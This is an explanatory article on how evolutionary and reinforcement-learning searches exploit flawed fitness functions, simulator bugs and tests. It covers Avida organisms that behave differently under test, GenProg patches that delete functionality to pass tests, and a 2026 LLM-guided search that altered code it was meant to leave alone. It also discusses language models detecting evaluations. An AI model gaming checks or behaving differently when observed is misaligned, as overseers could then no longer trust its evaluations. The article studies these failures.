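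Marc Schoenauer's team had a similar experience in geophysics, where researchers infer underground rock layers from the echoes of controlled explosions. The team scored layouts using a standard geological criterion for how well the waves align, and evolution produced layouts with very high scores. An expert rejected them as chaotic piles of angular rocks that nobody with "even the smallest experience in seismic data" would accept. The criterion had worked for geologists because they considered only plausible layouts.

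### How stronger selection can lower true performance

The invented numbers below illustrate extremal Goodhart, in which a correlation breaks down under strong selection. A programmer scores eight robots by the total distance they cover, but cares only about the distance they walk.

| Robot | Distance walked (m) | Distance gained by falling (m) | Score (m) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
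| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| D | 1.6 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| E | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| F | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| G | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| H | 0.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The eight robots walk 0.9 meters on average. Keeping the four with the highest scores raises the average distance to 1.1 meters, so mild selection helps. Keeping only the top two lowers it to 0.3 meters, and the top-scoring robot does not walk at all. The average score keeps rising, from about 1.7 meters for all eight to 3.0 for the top scorer, so a programmer who looked only at the scores would see steady progress.

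Among robots A to E, a higher score always means better walking. The relationship reverses among the highest scorers because falling can add more distance than walking. Breeding only from H would also remove the walking ability of D, E and F from the population.

### Why one patch often exposed another exploit

In the table, disqualifying H would make G the winner, but G also gets most of its distance from falling, which the score would still reward. Subtracting the distance gained by falling would make E, the best walker, the winner.

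Krcah's second score was closer to the first kind of patch. It ruled out the motionless tower, but it still measured the height of one part of the body, and a body can raise one part without jumping. The physicists who changed the carbon model ruled out atoms at the same point but still allowed other impossible arrangements. The highest-scoring exploit can also hide the others until the experimenter removes it, because candidates that use weaker loopholes leave fewer descendants.

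A patch is also a new rule, and it may have its own loophole. The processor limit on GenProg's candidates was meant to stop endless computation, and programs got around it by sleeping. Weimer lists other problems that candidates caused outside the score. Some shut down the command shell that had started them. Others used so much memory that the operating system began killing programs, sometimes including GenProg itself. Some sent developers so much email that Amazon, whose computers the team was renting, warned the team about spam. Random edits to working code can have such effects, and a score based on tests does not necessarily penalize them.

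The successful fixes removed whatever the exploit depended on. Once Sims's creatures had settled, their initial height gave them no energy to use, whatever their shape. Once food and poison appeared in random order, the previous result contained no information about the next object. Neither fix required the experimenter to list every way of falling or every alternating network. The search could also reach an intended solution in both tasks, because Sims's creatures could evolve other ways to move and the agents could evolve to learn.

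Lehman and colleagues write that in all the cases they describe of GenProg, a system that evolves patches for software bugs, changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behavior eventually led to improved programs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) covers more cases and is less favorable. It examined GenProg's reported repairs of 55 out of 105 defects in real software. For 37 of the 55, none of the patches gave correct outputs even on the original test inputs. Some tests had checked only whether the program exited with a success code, not what it output.

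Only 2 of the 105 defects had a correct patch. Of the 110 patches that gave correct outputs on the test inputs, 104 were equivalent to deleting functionality, as with the web server that lost POST. Some deletions introduced new security flaws. Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a simple system that can only remove functionality, to check how much the evolutionary search contributed. Kali found correct patches for 3 defects.

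They then corrected the scoring scripts, added tests that exposed each bad patch, and ran GenProg again on the defects it had patched incorrectly. This time it produced no patches. The stronger tests ruled out the known bad patches but did not make correct repairs easier to find.

Qi and colleagues give two possible reasons for GenProg's low success rate. GenProg's edits may not have been able to express the right repair. A later system could search a set of patches that included correct ones for 20 of the 105 defects, but only 3 of these were available to GenProg. The score may also have given too little guidance. Most of the faulty programs already passed every test but one, so a partly correct repair usually scored no higher than the original program. In addition, 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes in what the software did, which made the benchmark harder. This makes the low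 success rate less damning, but the scoring still accepted incorrect patches.

Better tests therefore don't always produce a better program, but they do stop a bad one from being counted as a success. Weimer recommends running every test on three useless programs before starting a search: an empty program, one that loops forever, and one that always crashes. This would have exposed the flaw in the sorting test before GenProg evolved anything, because an empty program would have passed it.

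## Exploits of simulator bugs and physical hardware, from 1994

Weimer's three useless programs can expose a bad test, but even a good fitness function depends on measurements from a simulator or device. If a mistake in the physics code lets a creature swim impossibly fast, the fitness function scores that speed like any other.

A simulator's developers mostly test it with movements they expect to see, but an evolutionary search tries far more. In *Unshackling Evolution*, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013) bred soft robots in populations of 30 for 1,000 generations, or about 30,000 simulated trials, and repeated this 35 times for each version of the experiment. Many of the roughly one million trials per version involved bodies that no engineer would have thought to test. Once a body triggers an error that raises its score, mutations in its descendants can trigger the error more often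 or more strongly, so the search can exploit a bug without any information about the code.

### Free energy from time steps

The creatures that Karl Sims bred to walk in 1994 obeyed the simulated physics when they fell over to score, but some of his swimmers exploited errors in it. Lehman and colleagues report that his simulator first used Euler's method, the simplest way to calculate motion in steps. This method treats velocities and forces as constant during each short step. The results were accurate enough for typical movements, but some creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that the errors accumulated and gave them extra energy, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

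A weight on a frictionless spring is the simplest case. Let w be its frequency (in radians per second), h the length of a time step, x the weight's position and v its velocity. Euler's method calculates

new x = x + hv

new v = v − hw²x.

The energy is proportional to v² + w²x². When the new values go into that formula, the terms containing xv cancel, which leaves

new energy = (1 + (wh)²) × old energy.

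A real frictionless spring would keep the same energy forever. With wh = 0.1, or about 63 steps per oscillation, the simulated spring's energy grows by 1 percent per step. After 100 steps, or fewer than two oscillations, it has 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times the energy it started with.

Because the frequency is squared, fast movement gains far more energy than slow movement. Over the same 100 steps, a spring ten times slower gains only 1 percent, while one twice as fast ends with about 50 times its original energy. If water resistance removes a fraction ch of the energy in each step, the average factor becomes 1 − ch + (wh)², which is greater than 1 only if w²h is greater than c. Slow movements then lose energy to the water, as they should, and only movements above a certain frequency gain it. A swimming creature is more complicated than a spring, but the example shows how the simulator could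 pass ordinary tests and still reward twitching.

Sims's jumping creatures exploited a different error, in the collision code. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the program threw it into the air. Sims fixed both errors, and the creatures then evolved physically possible movements. The system he published used a more accurate method to calculate motion, which estimates its error and adjusts the time step accordingly.

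Longer time steps also increase the error, and the soft-robot simulator used longer steps for smaller robots to save computing time. The robots were made of small cubes, some of which expanded and contracted like muscle while others provided soft or stiff support. The simulator estimated the step length it needed from the number of cubes. Each robot's score was the distance its center of mass moved. Lehman and colleagues recount that the robots evolved to have only a few cubes. The steps were then so long that the bottom cubes could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator corrected this by pushing the cubes upward, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

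The researchers increased damping on contact with the ground, set a larger minimum size, and adjusted the calculation of the time step so that robots sank into the ground less. The shortcut had been reasonable for comparing robots of similar size, but it let the robots' genes control the simulation's accuracy, so selection could favor inaccuracy.

### Overflows, crashes and a game that kept paying

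Robert Feldt, at Chalmers University in Sweden, evolved programs to control a system that brakes aircraft as they land. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and a computer sets how hard to brake the drums. According to *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998), the system had to stop aircraft of 4,000 to 25,000 kilograms arriving at 30 to 100 meters per second, without exceeding the limits of the brakes, the airframe or the pilot.

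Feldt expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He looked for a mistake in the evolutionary algorithm, found none, and then examined the simulator. Lehman and colleagues explain that the programs made the force on the cable too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over and the simulator sometimes recorded zero force. That meant no strain on the aircraft or the pilot and a perfect score, although the same braking would have been disastrous in reality.

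Such an error was especially serious for Feldt's project because he wanted many different programs for the same job, so that if one failed in use, the others could outvote it. The same simulator evaluated them all, so an error in it could introduce the same fault into every program. In his paper, he calls the evaluation environment a single point of failure and says it must be free of errors.

An exploit can also depend on a flaw in a competitor's software. In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's graduate course at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry was an evolved neural network whose output passed through an exponential function, which turns a signal of 20, for example, into about 485 million. This let the network choose squares very far away, and it won many games by immediately playing a legal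 but extremely distant move. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit.

NERO, a video game released in 2005, let players train robots that evolved during play. Players were supposed to build walls around their robots to teach them to go around obstacles. During development, the robots instead evolved a wiggle that carried them up the walls. The cause was a little-known bug in Torque, the commercial software that ran the game's physics. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots learned to walk around the walls.

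The largest jump in score came in Q*bert, an Atari game in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolutionary method from the 1970s to train neural networks to play it. In each round, the program made 798 copies of a network, added random noise to each copy's 1.7 million parameters, and played one game with each copy. The next round started from a weighted average of the best 50.

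One of the resulting networks completed the first level and then hopped around seemingly at random. The game did not move on to the next level, but the platforms began to blink and the score kept rising, reaching nearly a million by the time limit. Lehman and colleagues put the previous best at about 24,000. The on-screen counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over repeatedly. Chrabaszcz and colleagues had not known of the bug and could not explain it. The game's original developers had not known of it either, though they had worked on a different version. The bug was also hard to trigger, and the same network scored low in 22 of 30 test games that differed only in how they began.

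Another network repeatedly lured an enemy into following it off the edge of the pyramid. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say that the player lost a life each time but earned enough points for killing the enemy to win the life back, whereas Lehman and colleagues say that a known bug kept the game from counting the loss. The trick is a simulator exploit only if Lehman and colleagues are right; otherwise it is a tedious but legitimate way to play.

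### Circuits that depended on the room around them

Testing candidates on real hardware removes the difference between simulated and real physics. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex tested evolved circuits this way in Thompson (1996), *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells can be rewired by changing bits in its memory. Each genome was 1,800 bits that configured 100 cells in one corner of the chip. The circuit had to hold its output at one voltage for a 1 kHz tone and at another for a 10 kHz tone.

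Thompson gave the circuits no clock or outside components for measuring time. One cycle of either tone lasts roughly 100,000 times longer than the few nanoseconds a cell takes to pass on a signal, and many people thought the task impossible. For each of the 50 circuits in a generation, he played ten half-second bursts in random order and scored the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. His equipment measured the two tones slightly differently, so circuits that merely copied the input to the output scored some points, and the search got stuck on them. Thompson rescaled the readings to give these circuits a score of zero.

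After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, the best circuit did the job without visible error. To see how it worked, Thompson fixed the output of one cell after another at a constant value and kept each change that did no harm. Only 32 cells mattered. Some of these were not connected in any way that could affect the output, yet fixing one of them badly disrupted the circuit. He suggested that they influenced their neighbors through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, which designers of digital chips try to avoid.

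Thompson found that the circuit worked perfectly across the roughly 10°C range of temperatures that had occurred during the experiment. When he heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the windows on a cold evening, the output for one of the two tones briefly dropped or jumped to the wrong voltage. Lehman and colleagues describe greater sensitivity, writing that the circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature. They also write that it relied on the manufacturing quirks of that particular chip.

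To test whether the circuit would work on another chip, he moved it to a different region of the same chip. Its score fell by about 7 percent. Another member of the final population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score in the new region, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The circuit depended on the silicon it ran on, but it was less fragile than later accounts suggest.

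Thompson's score had never included performance on other chips or at other temperatures, so nothing selected for circuits that could work under those conditions. He proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. Like randomizing the order of food and poison, this stops a candidate from relying on something that changes between tests. Thompson did not claim that it was certain to work, since no set of tests can include every combination of conditions.

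Paul Layzell found a stranger dependence when he tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal of its own. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes the equipment, which connected ten transistors through a grid of programmable switches. The target was a 25 kHz signal, produced without the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing. Random transistor networks almost never oscillate, so Layzell also gave points for a strong output, even if it was only noise, to give the search a starting point.

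Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 percent of the target. Some other circuits scored well but showed only a faint, unsteady signal on an oscilloscope. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were probably amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, and that the waves were steady enough during the two-millisecond measurement to pass for an oscillation. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. In many of these circuits, the output voltage rose when someone held a hand nearby.

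Layzell had anticipated interference from the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply, so his scoring formula gave no credit for frequencies of 60 Hz or below. This did not exclude the radio waves, because their frequency was higher. Even some circuits that did oscillate depended on their surroundings, and stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In Layzell's earlier experiments, circuits had come to rely on the internal resistance of the oscilloscope measuring them to complete the circuit, and they failed when he unplugged the oscilloscope.

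Bird and Layzell see an advantage in this, since the search had in effect built a new sensor. They argue that the search could not have done so in a simulation, which includes only the signals its programmer thought to model. For the same reason, physical experiments are harder to secure against exploits, because nobody can list everything that reaches a circuit on a laboratory bench, as a programmer in principle can for a simulation.

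### Restrictions overcome without a bug

A search can also get around a restriction without breaking the laws of physics. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers had a robot arm move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They used MAP-Elites, a search algorithm that keeps the best candidate of each kind. In a follow-up, the researchers disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close on command, and expected the arm to manage only clumsy pushes.

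The search found movements that opened the gripper by force. The arm pushed the box toward its own base, moved the gripper in close, and then swept quickly across the table so that the impact drove the fingers apart and around the box. The arm could then carry the box to many more places. The researchers had disabled the command to open the gripper, but the fingers could still move if something struck them hard enough. Nothing in the account suggests a physics error. To prevent grasping, the researchers would have had to lock the fingers in place or remove them.

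### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) reported both kinds of surprise in one system. The experiment, conducted at OpenAI, used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a neural network so that actions followed by higher reward become more likely. The reward serves the same purpose as a fitness function, although reinforcement learning has no genomes or offspring.

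One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated arena with random walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Seekers could not move for the first 40 percent of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. At every step after that, each hider received +1 if no hider was visible to a seeker and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. Agents received no direct reward for using boxes or ramps, and lost 10 points if they strayed too far outside the play area.

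At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them in place. After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb into the shelters. Within another 10 million, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before building their shelters.

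The researchers thought this would be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box, and ride the box to the shelter. OpenAI called this box surfing. According to Quanta Magazine, the team had predicted hiding, chasing and fort building, but not box surfing.

Box surfing was possible because the program let an agent move by applying a force to itself, even when it was not touching the ground. Grabbing an object attached the agent to it, so a seeker standing on a box could grab the box, propel itself through the air, and take the box along. A person standing on a box cannot do this because they can only push against the box itself.

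The researchers left this error in place, and the hiders learned to counter it by locking every box before they built a shelter. But hiders in teams of one or two often ran out of time, and the hiders' average reward kept falling even after they had learned this defense.

Baker and colleagues mention other exploits of the environment, including hiders running out of the arena while shielding themselves with boxes. OpenAI says in its post about the experiment that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine.

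In a variant of the game, the hiders found an unexpected strategy without exploiting any such error. Seekers earned points by collecting food, hiders lost points whenever they did, and the researchers hoped that the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation period to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. When the researchers penalized hiders for going near the walls throughout the game, the hiders stayed near the center and used a long box to push the seekers into the corner, which took about twice as long to learn.

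### Why a patched simulator is not a proven one

Lehman and colleagues call the useful side of these exploits "unintended debugging". The wall-climbing robots led NERO's developers to a bug in software they had not written, and the Q*bert network found one that decades of play had not brought to the developers' attention. Feldt later proposed using evolution to test software, and Lehman and colleagues credit his work with helping to establish a research field on the subject. Sims called evolution a lazy and often amusing way to debug a physics simulator, but not necessarily the most practical one.

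One weakness is that selection favors only errors that raise the score, and it can hide the others. In 1996, David Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving networks to steer a simulated robot arm toward a target. After a change to the simulator, the search took five times as long as before. They watched the arm and saw that its main motor no longer worked. The networks had learned to turn the elbow slowly away from the target and then whip it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot around. The arm still reached its targets, so a researcher who checked only the final success rate might never have noticed the fault.

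People also have to recognize an exploit when it appears. Feldt became suspicious because his programs were too good too soon, and the radio circuits' behavior was visible on an oscilloscope. An error that made a plausible swimmer a few percent faster would be much easier to miss.

Fixing an exploit only stops the search from using that particular error. After the physicists corrected their carbon model, the next search produced another impossible arrangement. A run without exploits is also weak evidence that the simulator has no errors left, because the result depends on how long and how broad the search was. If OpenAI had stopped training after 300 million games, it would not have seen box surfing, even though the rule that allowed it was there from the start. When the researchers removed the walls from the arena but kept the same movement rule, the agents went through at most four of the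 six stages.

Rerunning a simulation with a shorter time step can reveal some errors. If a creature gains energy because the time step is too long, shortening it should reduce the creature's advantage. In the spring example, halving the step cuts the growth in energy over the same simulated time from 2.7 times to about 1.65, whereas a correct result would hardly change. This check would cast doubt on Sims's twitching swimmers and on the vibrating soft robots. It would not detect box surfing, because the movement rule is wrong at any step length.

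## Digital organisms that hid their abilities from a test, from the 2000s

A check such as rerunning a simulation with shorter time steps depends on the candidate behaving the same way during the check as it would otherwise. In the early 2000s, Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, found that self-copying programs he was testing one at a time had evolved to behave differently in the test than in the population.

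### How Avida rewards computation

Ofria's programs ran in Avida, a successor to Tierra. In 1992 the physicist Chris Adami tried to get Tierra's organisms to evolve arithmetic by giving extra processor time to any organism whose output was, for example, the sum of two of its inputs. Ofria and Wilke write in *Avida* that this worked for simple tasks, but that Tierra had too many limitations for such experiments. In the summer of 1993, Ofria and C. Titus Brown joined Adami to write a new platform.

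As in Tierra, each organism is a program with its own simulated processor. It copies itself one instruction at a time, with occasional random errors at a rate the experimenter chooses. The default language has 26 instructions, and any sequence of them is a legal program, though most do nothing useful. An offspring usually replaces another member of the population.

An organism can leave more offspring by copying itself in fewer steps or by getting a faster processor. To get a faster processor, it has to read numbers from its surroundings, perform a logical operation on them, and output the result. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2008) used random strings of 32 binary digits as inputs, and each rewarded operation doubled an organism's speed. Organisms therefore routinely read numbers and act on them.

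Avida also has a separate test environment, where researchers can run an organism outside the population. Ofria and Wilke describe an experiment in which researchers undid every mutation that had no effect on fitness and kept the helpful and harmful ones. Biologists cannot do this in living populations, and it works in Avida only if each mutation is classified correctly.

### Ofria's experiment in three rounds

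Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. A lineage benefits from performing tasks, which speeds up its replication, and from having a genome that mutations rarely damage. To study the second effect separately, he tried to stop replication from getting faster. Lehman and colleagues recount that he set the system to pause at every mutation and measure the mutant's replication rate in isolation. The system removed the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent and otherwise left it in the population.

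Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria eventually realized that every test used the same input numbers. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them, so they passed a test that removed only faster mutants. A mutant that failed to replicate would not have looked suspicious, because many mutations in Avida are lethal. In the population, where the inputs varied, the organisms performed their tasks and copied themselves quickly.

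Ofria had told the magazine Discover (2005) a slightly different version, in which the organisms stopped processing numbers during the test. They would have lost their extra speed, but not necessarily their ability to replicate. Either response would have passed the test. Neither account includes the organisms' code or the number of runs, so it is unclear how readily the behavior evolves.

Two mutations could have been enough to produce this behavior, without the organisms working out that they were in a test. The first makes a program stall on inputs that share some feature with the test numbers. This mutant replicates no faster than its parent, so it passes the test, and it loses little in the population if such inputs are rare there. The second mutation, in a descendant, adds a rewarded task. During the test, the program stalls before it reaches the new task, so the improvement goes undetected.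 Every later improvement in that lineage can pass the same way. This would also explain the delay before replication rates rose, since improvements could accumulate only after the stalling had evolved.

For the second round, Ofria drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the population. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. The organisms now sometimes skipped the tasks that sped up their replication. A program can do this without a random-number generator by, for example, performing a task only when an input is odd, which happens about half the time with random inputs. A mutant that happens to skip the task during its test appears no faster than its parent.

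An invented example shows why a single test is not enough. Suppose that a task doubles an organism's speed and that a mutant performs it half the time. Half of these mutants pass the test. In the population, the survivors and their descendants average 1.5 times the normal speed. If they also multiply 1.5 times as fast as ordinary organisms in each generation, their lead after ten generations is

1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58.

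A survivor then has about 58 times as many descendants as an ordinary organism. Counting the mutants that the test removed halves the advantage to about 29 times. Even a test that removed 99 of every 100 such mutants would only delay the outcome, because by the twelfth generation the one survivor would have more descendants than 100 ordinary organisms.

This illustration ignores further mutation, which matters because the system tests every new mutant. If a fraction m of offspring mutate in each generation and half of those fail the test, the lineage's relative growth falls from 1.5 to 1.5 × (1 − m/2). The lineage still gains on the others if fewer than two thirds of its offspring mutate, but above that, repeated testing would stop it from gaining.

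Ofria's third method worked. He tracked replication rates along each organism's lineage, the chain of ancestors that led to it, and removed any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. An organism can pass a single test by luck, but a faster processor helps its lineage only if the lineage replicates faster, and the new rule acted directly on replication rate. It also helped that Ofria knew which quantity he wanted to hold constant and could measure it in every organism. The 2005 article, in which Ofria says he "can't get them to stop adapting", covers only the first round.

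### Lineages that became harder to change

Selection can also undermine an experimenter's plan when the organisms face no test. Evolution needs mutation, but most mutations that have an effect are harmful, so lineages can benefit from protection against them.

Clune and colleagues tested whether evolution would find the best mutation rate on its own. They first ran Avida populations of 3,600 organisms for about 15,000 generations at 15 fixed rates. The populations adapted best with about 4.6 mutations per genome per generation. They then let each organism's rate change slightly when it reproduced, starting some populations above the best rate and others below it. In both groups, the rates ended far below the best one, and those that started above it passed through it and kept falling.

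Populations held at the best mutation rate finished with a fitness equivalent to about 48 doublings of replication speed. Populations whose rates could change managed about 15 doublings if their rates started high and 4 if they started low. Yet in direct competition, organisms that did not mutate drove otherwise identical organisms with the best rate to extinction in all 50 trials, each time in fewer than 40 generations. The nonmutating organisms had fewer damaged offspring immediately, while the benefits of mutation came later.

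In the study's main experiment, the software set each offspring's mutation rate by multiplying its parent's rate by a random factor, so the rate could become tiny but never reach zero. Lehman and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that evolution "turned off mutations entirely". The researchers set the rate to zero themselves for the competitions. The effect also depended on the problem. In a simplified world where organisms could improve through a series of small beneficial steps, the populations evolved rates close to the best one. They failed to do so when reaching a better design required passing through several worse ones, as is common in standard Avida.

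Useless code can also protect programs from harmful changes. In early experiments with genetic programming, which evolves computer programs, the programs kept growing until the search became very slow. Researchers call this growth bloat. Much of the added code could be deleted without changing what a program did, but it made random changes less likely to hit working instructions. If reproduction changes one instruction at random, a program of 20 working instructions always has a working one altered. Adding 180 useless instructions reduces the chance to one in ten. The longer program scores no better, but more of its offspring work as well as it does. Bloat wastes computing time and slows improvement, because fewer random changes affect what the programs do.

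A third kind of protection appeared in Aevol, a system whose organisms have double-stranded genomes modeled on those of bacteria. *Genetic Architecture Promotes the Evolution and Maintenance of Cooperation* (Frénoy, Taddei and Misevic, 2013) studied organisms that could secrete a substance that helped their neighbors. Secretion carried a fitness penalty, so an organism that stopped secreting but still benefited from its neighbors' secretions had an advantage. The researchers first bred 50 strong cooperators by rewarding secretion directly. They then replaced the reward with the penalty and let several copies of each population evolve.

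Secretion fell in every population, but populations descended from certain ancestors consistently kept more of it, even though all the ancestors had secreted similar amounts at the start. The difference came from how their genes were arranged. Some secretion genes overlapped with genes the organism needed for its own metabolism, so that the same stretch of the genome encoded both, read from the opposite strand or from a different starting point. Others shared the signals that start and stop the reading of a metabolic gene. A mutation that disabled such a secretion gene was therefore likely to damage metabolism too, and selection removed the mutant.

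To test this explanation, Frénoy and colleagues made large numbers of mutants from each ancestor. Secretion lasted longer in populations where fewer mutations reduced it without also harming metabolism. The team also evolved cooperation from scratch, without rewarding it directly. When secretion carried a large fitness penalty, secretion genes became linked to metabolic genes more often than metabolic genes were linked to one another. When the penalty was small, there was no such difference, so crowded genomes alone probably don't explain the links. Lehman and colleagues describe the secretion genes as hiding from natural selection, but the genes were still as exposed to mutation as before, and losing them now did more harm to the organism.

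### Test-dependent behavior without intent

None of these programs intended to deceive anyone. The standard Avida processor has three registers and two stacks for storing numbers, and nothing in Ofria's account suggests that his organisms represented him or the purpose of his test. In the first round, mutation and selection alone produced programs that behaved differently when tested. This required a difference between the test and their usual environment that the programs could respond to, and a penalty for what the test revealed. If Ofria had recorded the replication rates without removing any mutants, stalling would have brought no advantage.

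The organisms recognized a test, in this limited sense, only in the first round. In the second, they could no longer tell the test from ordinary life by its inputs, and some mutants got through because they behaved inconsistently. The low mutation rates, bloated programs and overlapping genes are evidence that selection can preserve traits an experimenter wants to change, but they were not responses to a test.

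Language models can also distinguish tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models, and in all of them a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to separate test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model might behave better because it detects a test, or worse because its actions have no real consequences. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that saying they are being tested has little effect on what reasoning models do. The mechanism also differs from the one in Avida, where Ofria's organisms inherited a fixed response to particular numbers, which spread because the test removed their competitors' faster offspring. A language model can use general knowledge from its training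 to identify a test it has never encountered, within a single conversation. Training that repeatedly penalized whatever one fixed test revealed would be closer to Ofria's first round.

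## The 2018 collection of anecdotes and what it can prove

Ofria's account of his three rounds is one of 32 anecdotes in the collection by Lehman and colleagues, which appeared online in 2018 and in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020. The collection also includes many of the other exploits described so far. AI safety researchers have since used these stories to argue that goals are hard to specify, so it matters how the organizers chose them and how much they can prove.

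### How the organizers gathered the stories

Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic sent a call for anecdotes to digital evolution mailing lists and received 90 submissions. They chose a set of "greatest hits" and made every co-author of a chosen submission a co-author of the article. The published anecdotes draw on the work of more than 50 researchers. The organizers found that the anecdotes fell into four categories: fitness functions that rewarded the wrong thing, bugs that evolution exposed, legitimate solutions that exceeded the experimenters' expectations, and unplanned resemblances to living things.

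Before the 2018 collection, researchers had mostly told these stories to one another in laboratories and at conferences. Lehman and colleagues give three reasons for this. Many scientists consider surprise too subjective for a research article. The surprising result often had nothing to do with the question under study, or interfered with studying it. And articles conventionally report only the final, successful experiments, which reviewers often insist on.

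Researchers did not always recognize the importance of their findings. Carole Knibbe, then a doctoral student working on the Aevol system, told the bioinformatician Laurent Duret that her project had produced nothing interesting. Her only clear result was that the mutation rate affected the size of both the coding and noncoding parts of the genome, which she thought was trivial. Duret replied that the noncoding result was new, since no model had predicted it. The simulated genomes had reproduced a pattern known from microbes, whose genomes tend to be smaller where mutation rates are higher.

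Some researchers now publish such failures along with their results. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that decide what a language model should keep in its limited working memory. An appendix reports two exploits. In one, the scoring code never checked whether a program stayed within the memory budget. In the other, the search altered code it was supposed to leave alone. The researchers threw out the resulting high score and instead reported an earlier program that the search had discarded.

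### What the stories can support

The collection is good evidence that exploits occur in many kinds of system. Its cases involve simulated animals, circuit boards, video games, program repair and self-copying code. They come from many laboratories over almost three decades, so one faulty simulator or careless team cannot explain them all.

The 2018 collection cannot show how often exploits occur, because nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened. If the field had carried out 100,000 evolutionary runs, for example, an exploit rate of one in ten would have produced 10,000 stories, and a rate of one in a thousand would have produced 100. Either rate could have led to 90 submissions.

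Lehman and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the number and diversity of cases suggest that surprise is common "rather than a rare exception". They may be right, but the collection favors striking cases, because a researcher had to remember each story and think it worth sending, and the organizers then chose the best. The collection is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out exploits that nobody noticed.

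The preference for a good story may also have made the collection less accurate. The accounts are first-hand and the organizers describe them as fact-checked, but the accounts of the evolved lens, Thompson's circuit and the mutation rates in Avida are all more dramatic than the original papers.

Lehman and colleagues propose going beyond anecdotes by surveying how often researchers in the field are surprised. They note that the survey would rely on self-reports, and that checking these against physiological signals recorded while people work would probably be expensive. Nobody appears to have carried out the survey.

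The nearest equivalent, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), examined a narrower question in another field. Its researchers corresponded with people who had published work on training driving software with reinforcement learning. The teams behind eight publications explained how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the software drove satisfactorily. Of the ten papers the study examined most closely, only one thoroughly described its reward function and related settings. If researchers elsewhere work the same way, most reward functions that failed are missing from the literature.

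The closest thing to a rate for an evolutionary system comes from Qi and colleagues, who audited the repairs reported for GenProg and found that most were incorrect. Unlike the anecdotes, the audit includes unremarkable cases, but it covers only one program and one set of defects.

### Surprises that were valid solutions

Some results that looked suspicious turned out to be correct. Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients. The organisms could sense nutrient beneath them and whether they needed to turn, but not whether they had reached the end of the trail. They gained points for covering more of the trail and lost points for stepping off it, so the researchers expected even the best organism to take one step past the end. In one run, an organism got a perfect score because it had evolved a step counter that let it stop exactly at the end.

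Counting a fixed number of steps works only if the distance stays the same, so the step counter closely resembles the networks that exploited the alternation of food and poison. But the experiments had different purposes. Ellefsen and colleagues wanted to study learning, which those networks avoided. Grabowski's team wanted organisms that could navigate a trail, and counting steps is one way to do that.

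Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could recover from damage within two minutes. They prepared it by using MAP-Elites in simulation to find the fastest gait for every combination of how much each foot touched the ground. The team assumed that the robot could not walk without any foot ever touching the ground, but the search found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The program ignored the first few tenths of a second, so the robot's starting position did not count. The elbow gait was useful because the team wanted the robot to have a gait ready for any injury.

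Babak Hodjat's case looked most like an exploit. Hodjat was testing a computing platform on the multiplexer problem, in which a program must learn which input signal to pass on, and the platform evolved solutions that seemed to have too few rules to solve it. The experimenters suspected a bug in the fitness calculation, so they tested one of these solutions on every possible case, and it passed them all. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the platform's logic engine evaluated them. The rules were correct on this engine but might fail on one that used a different order.

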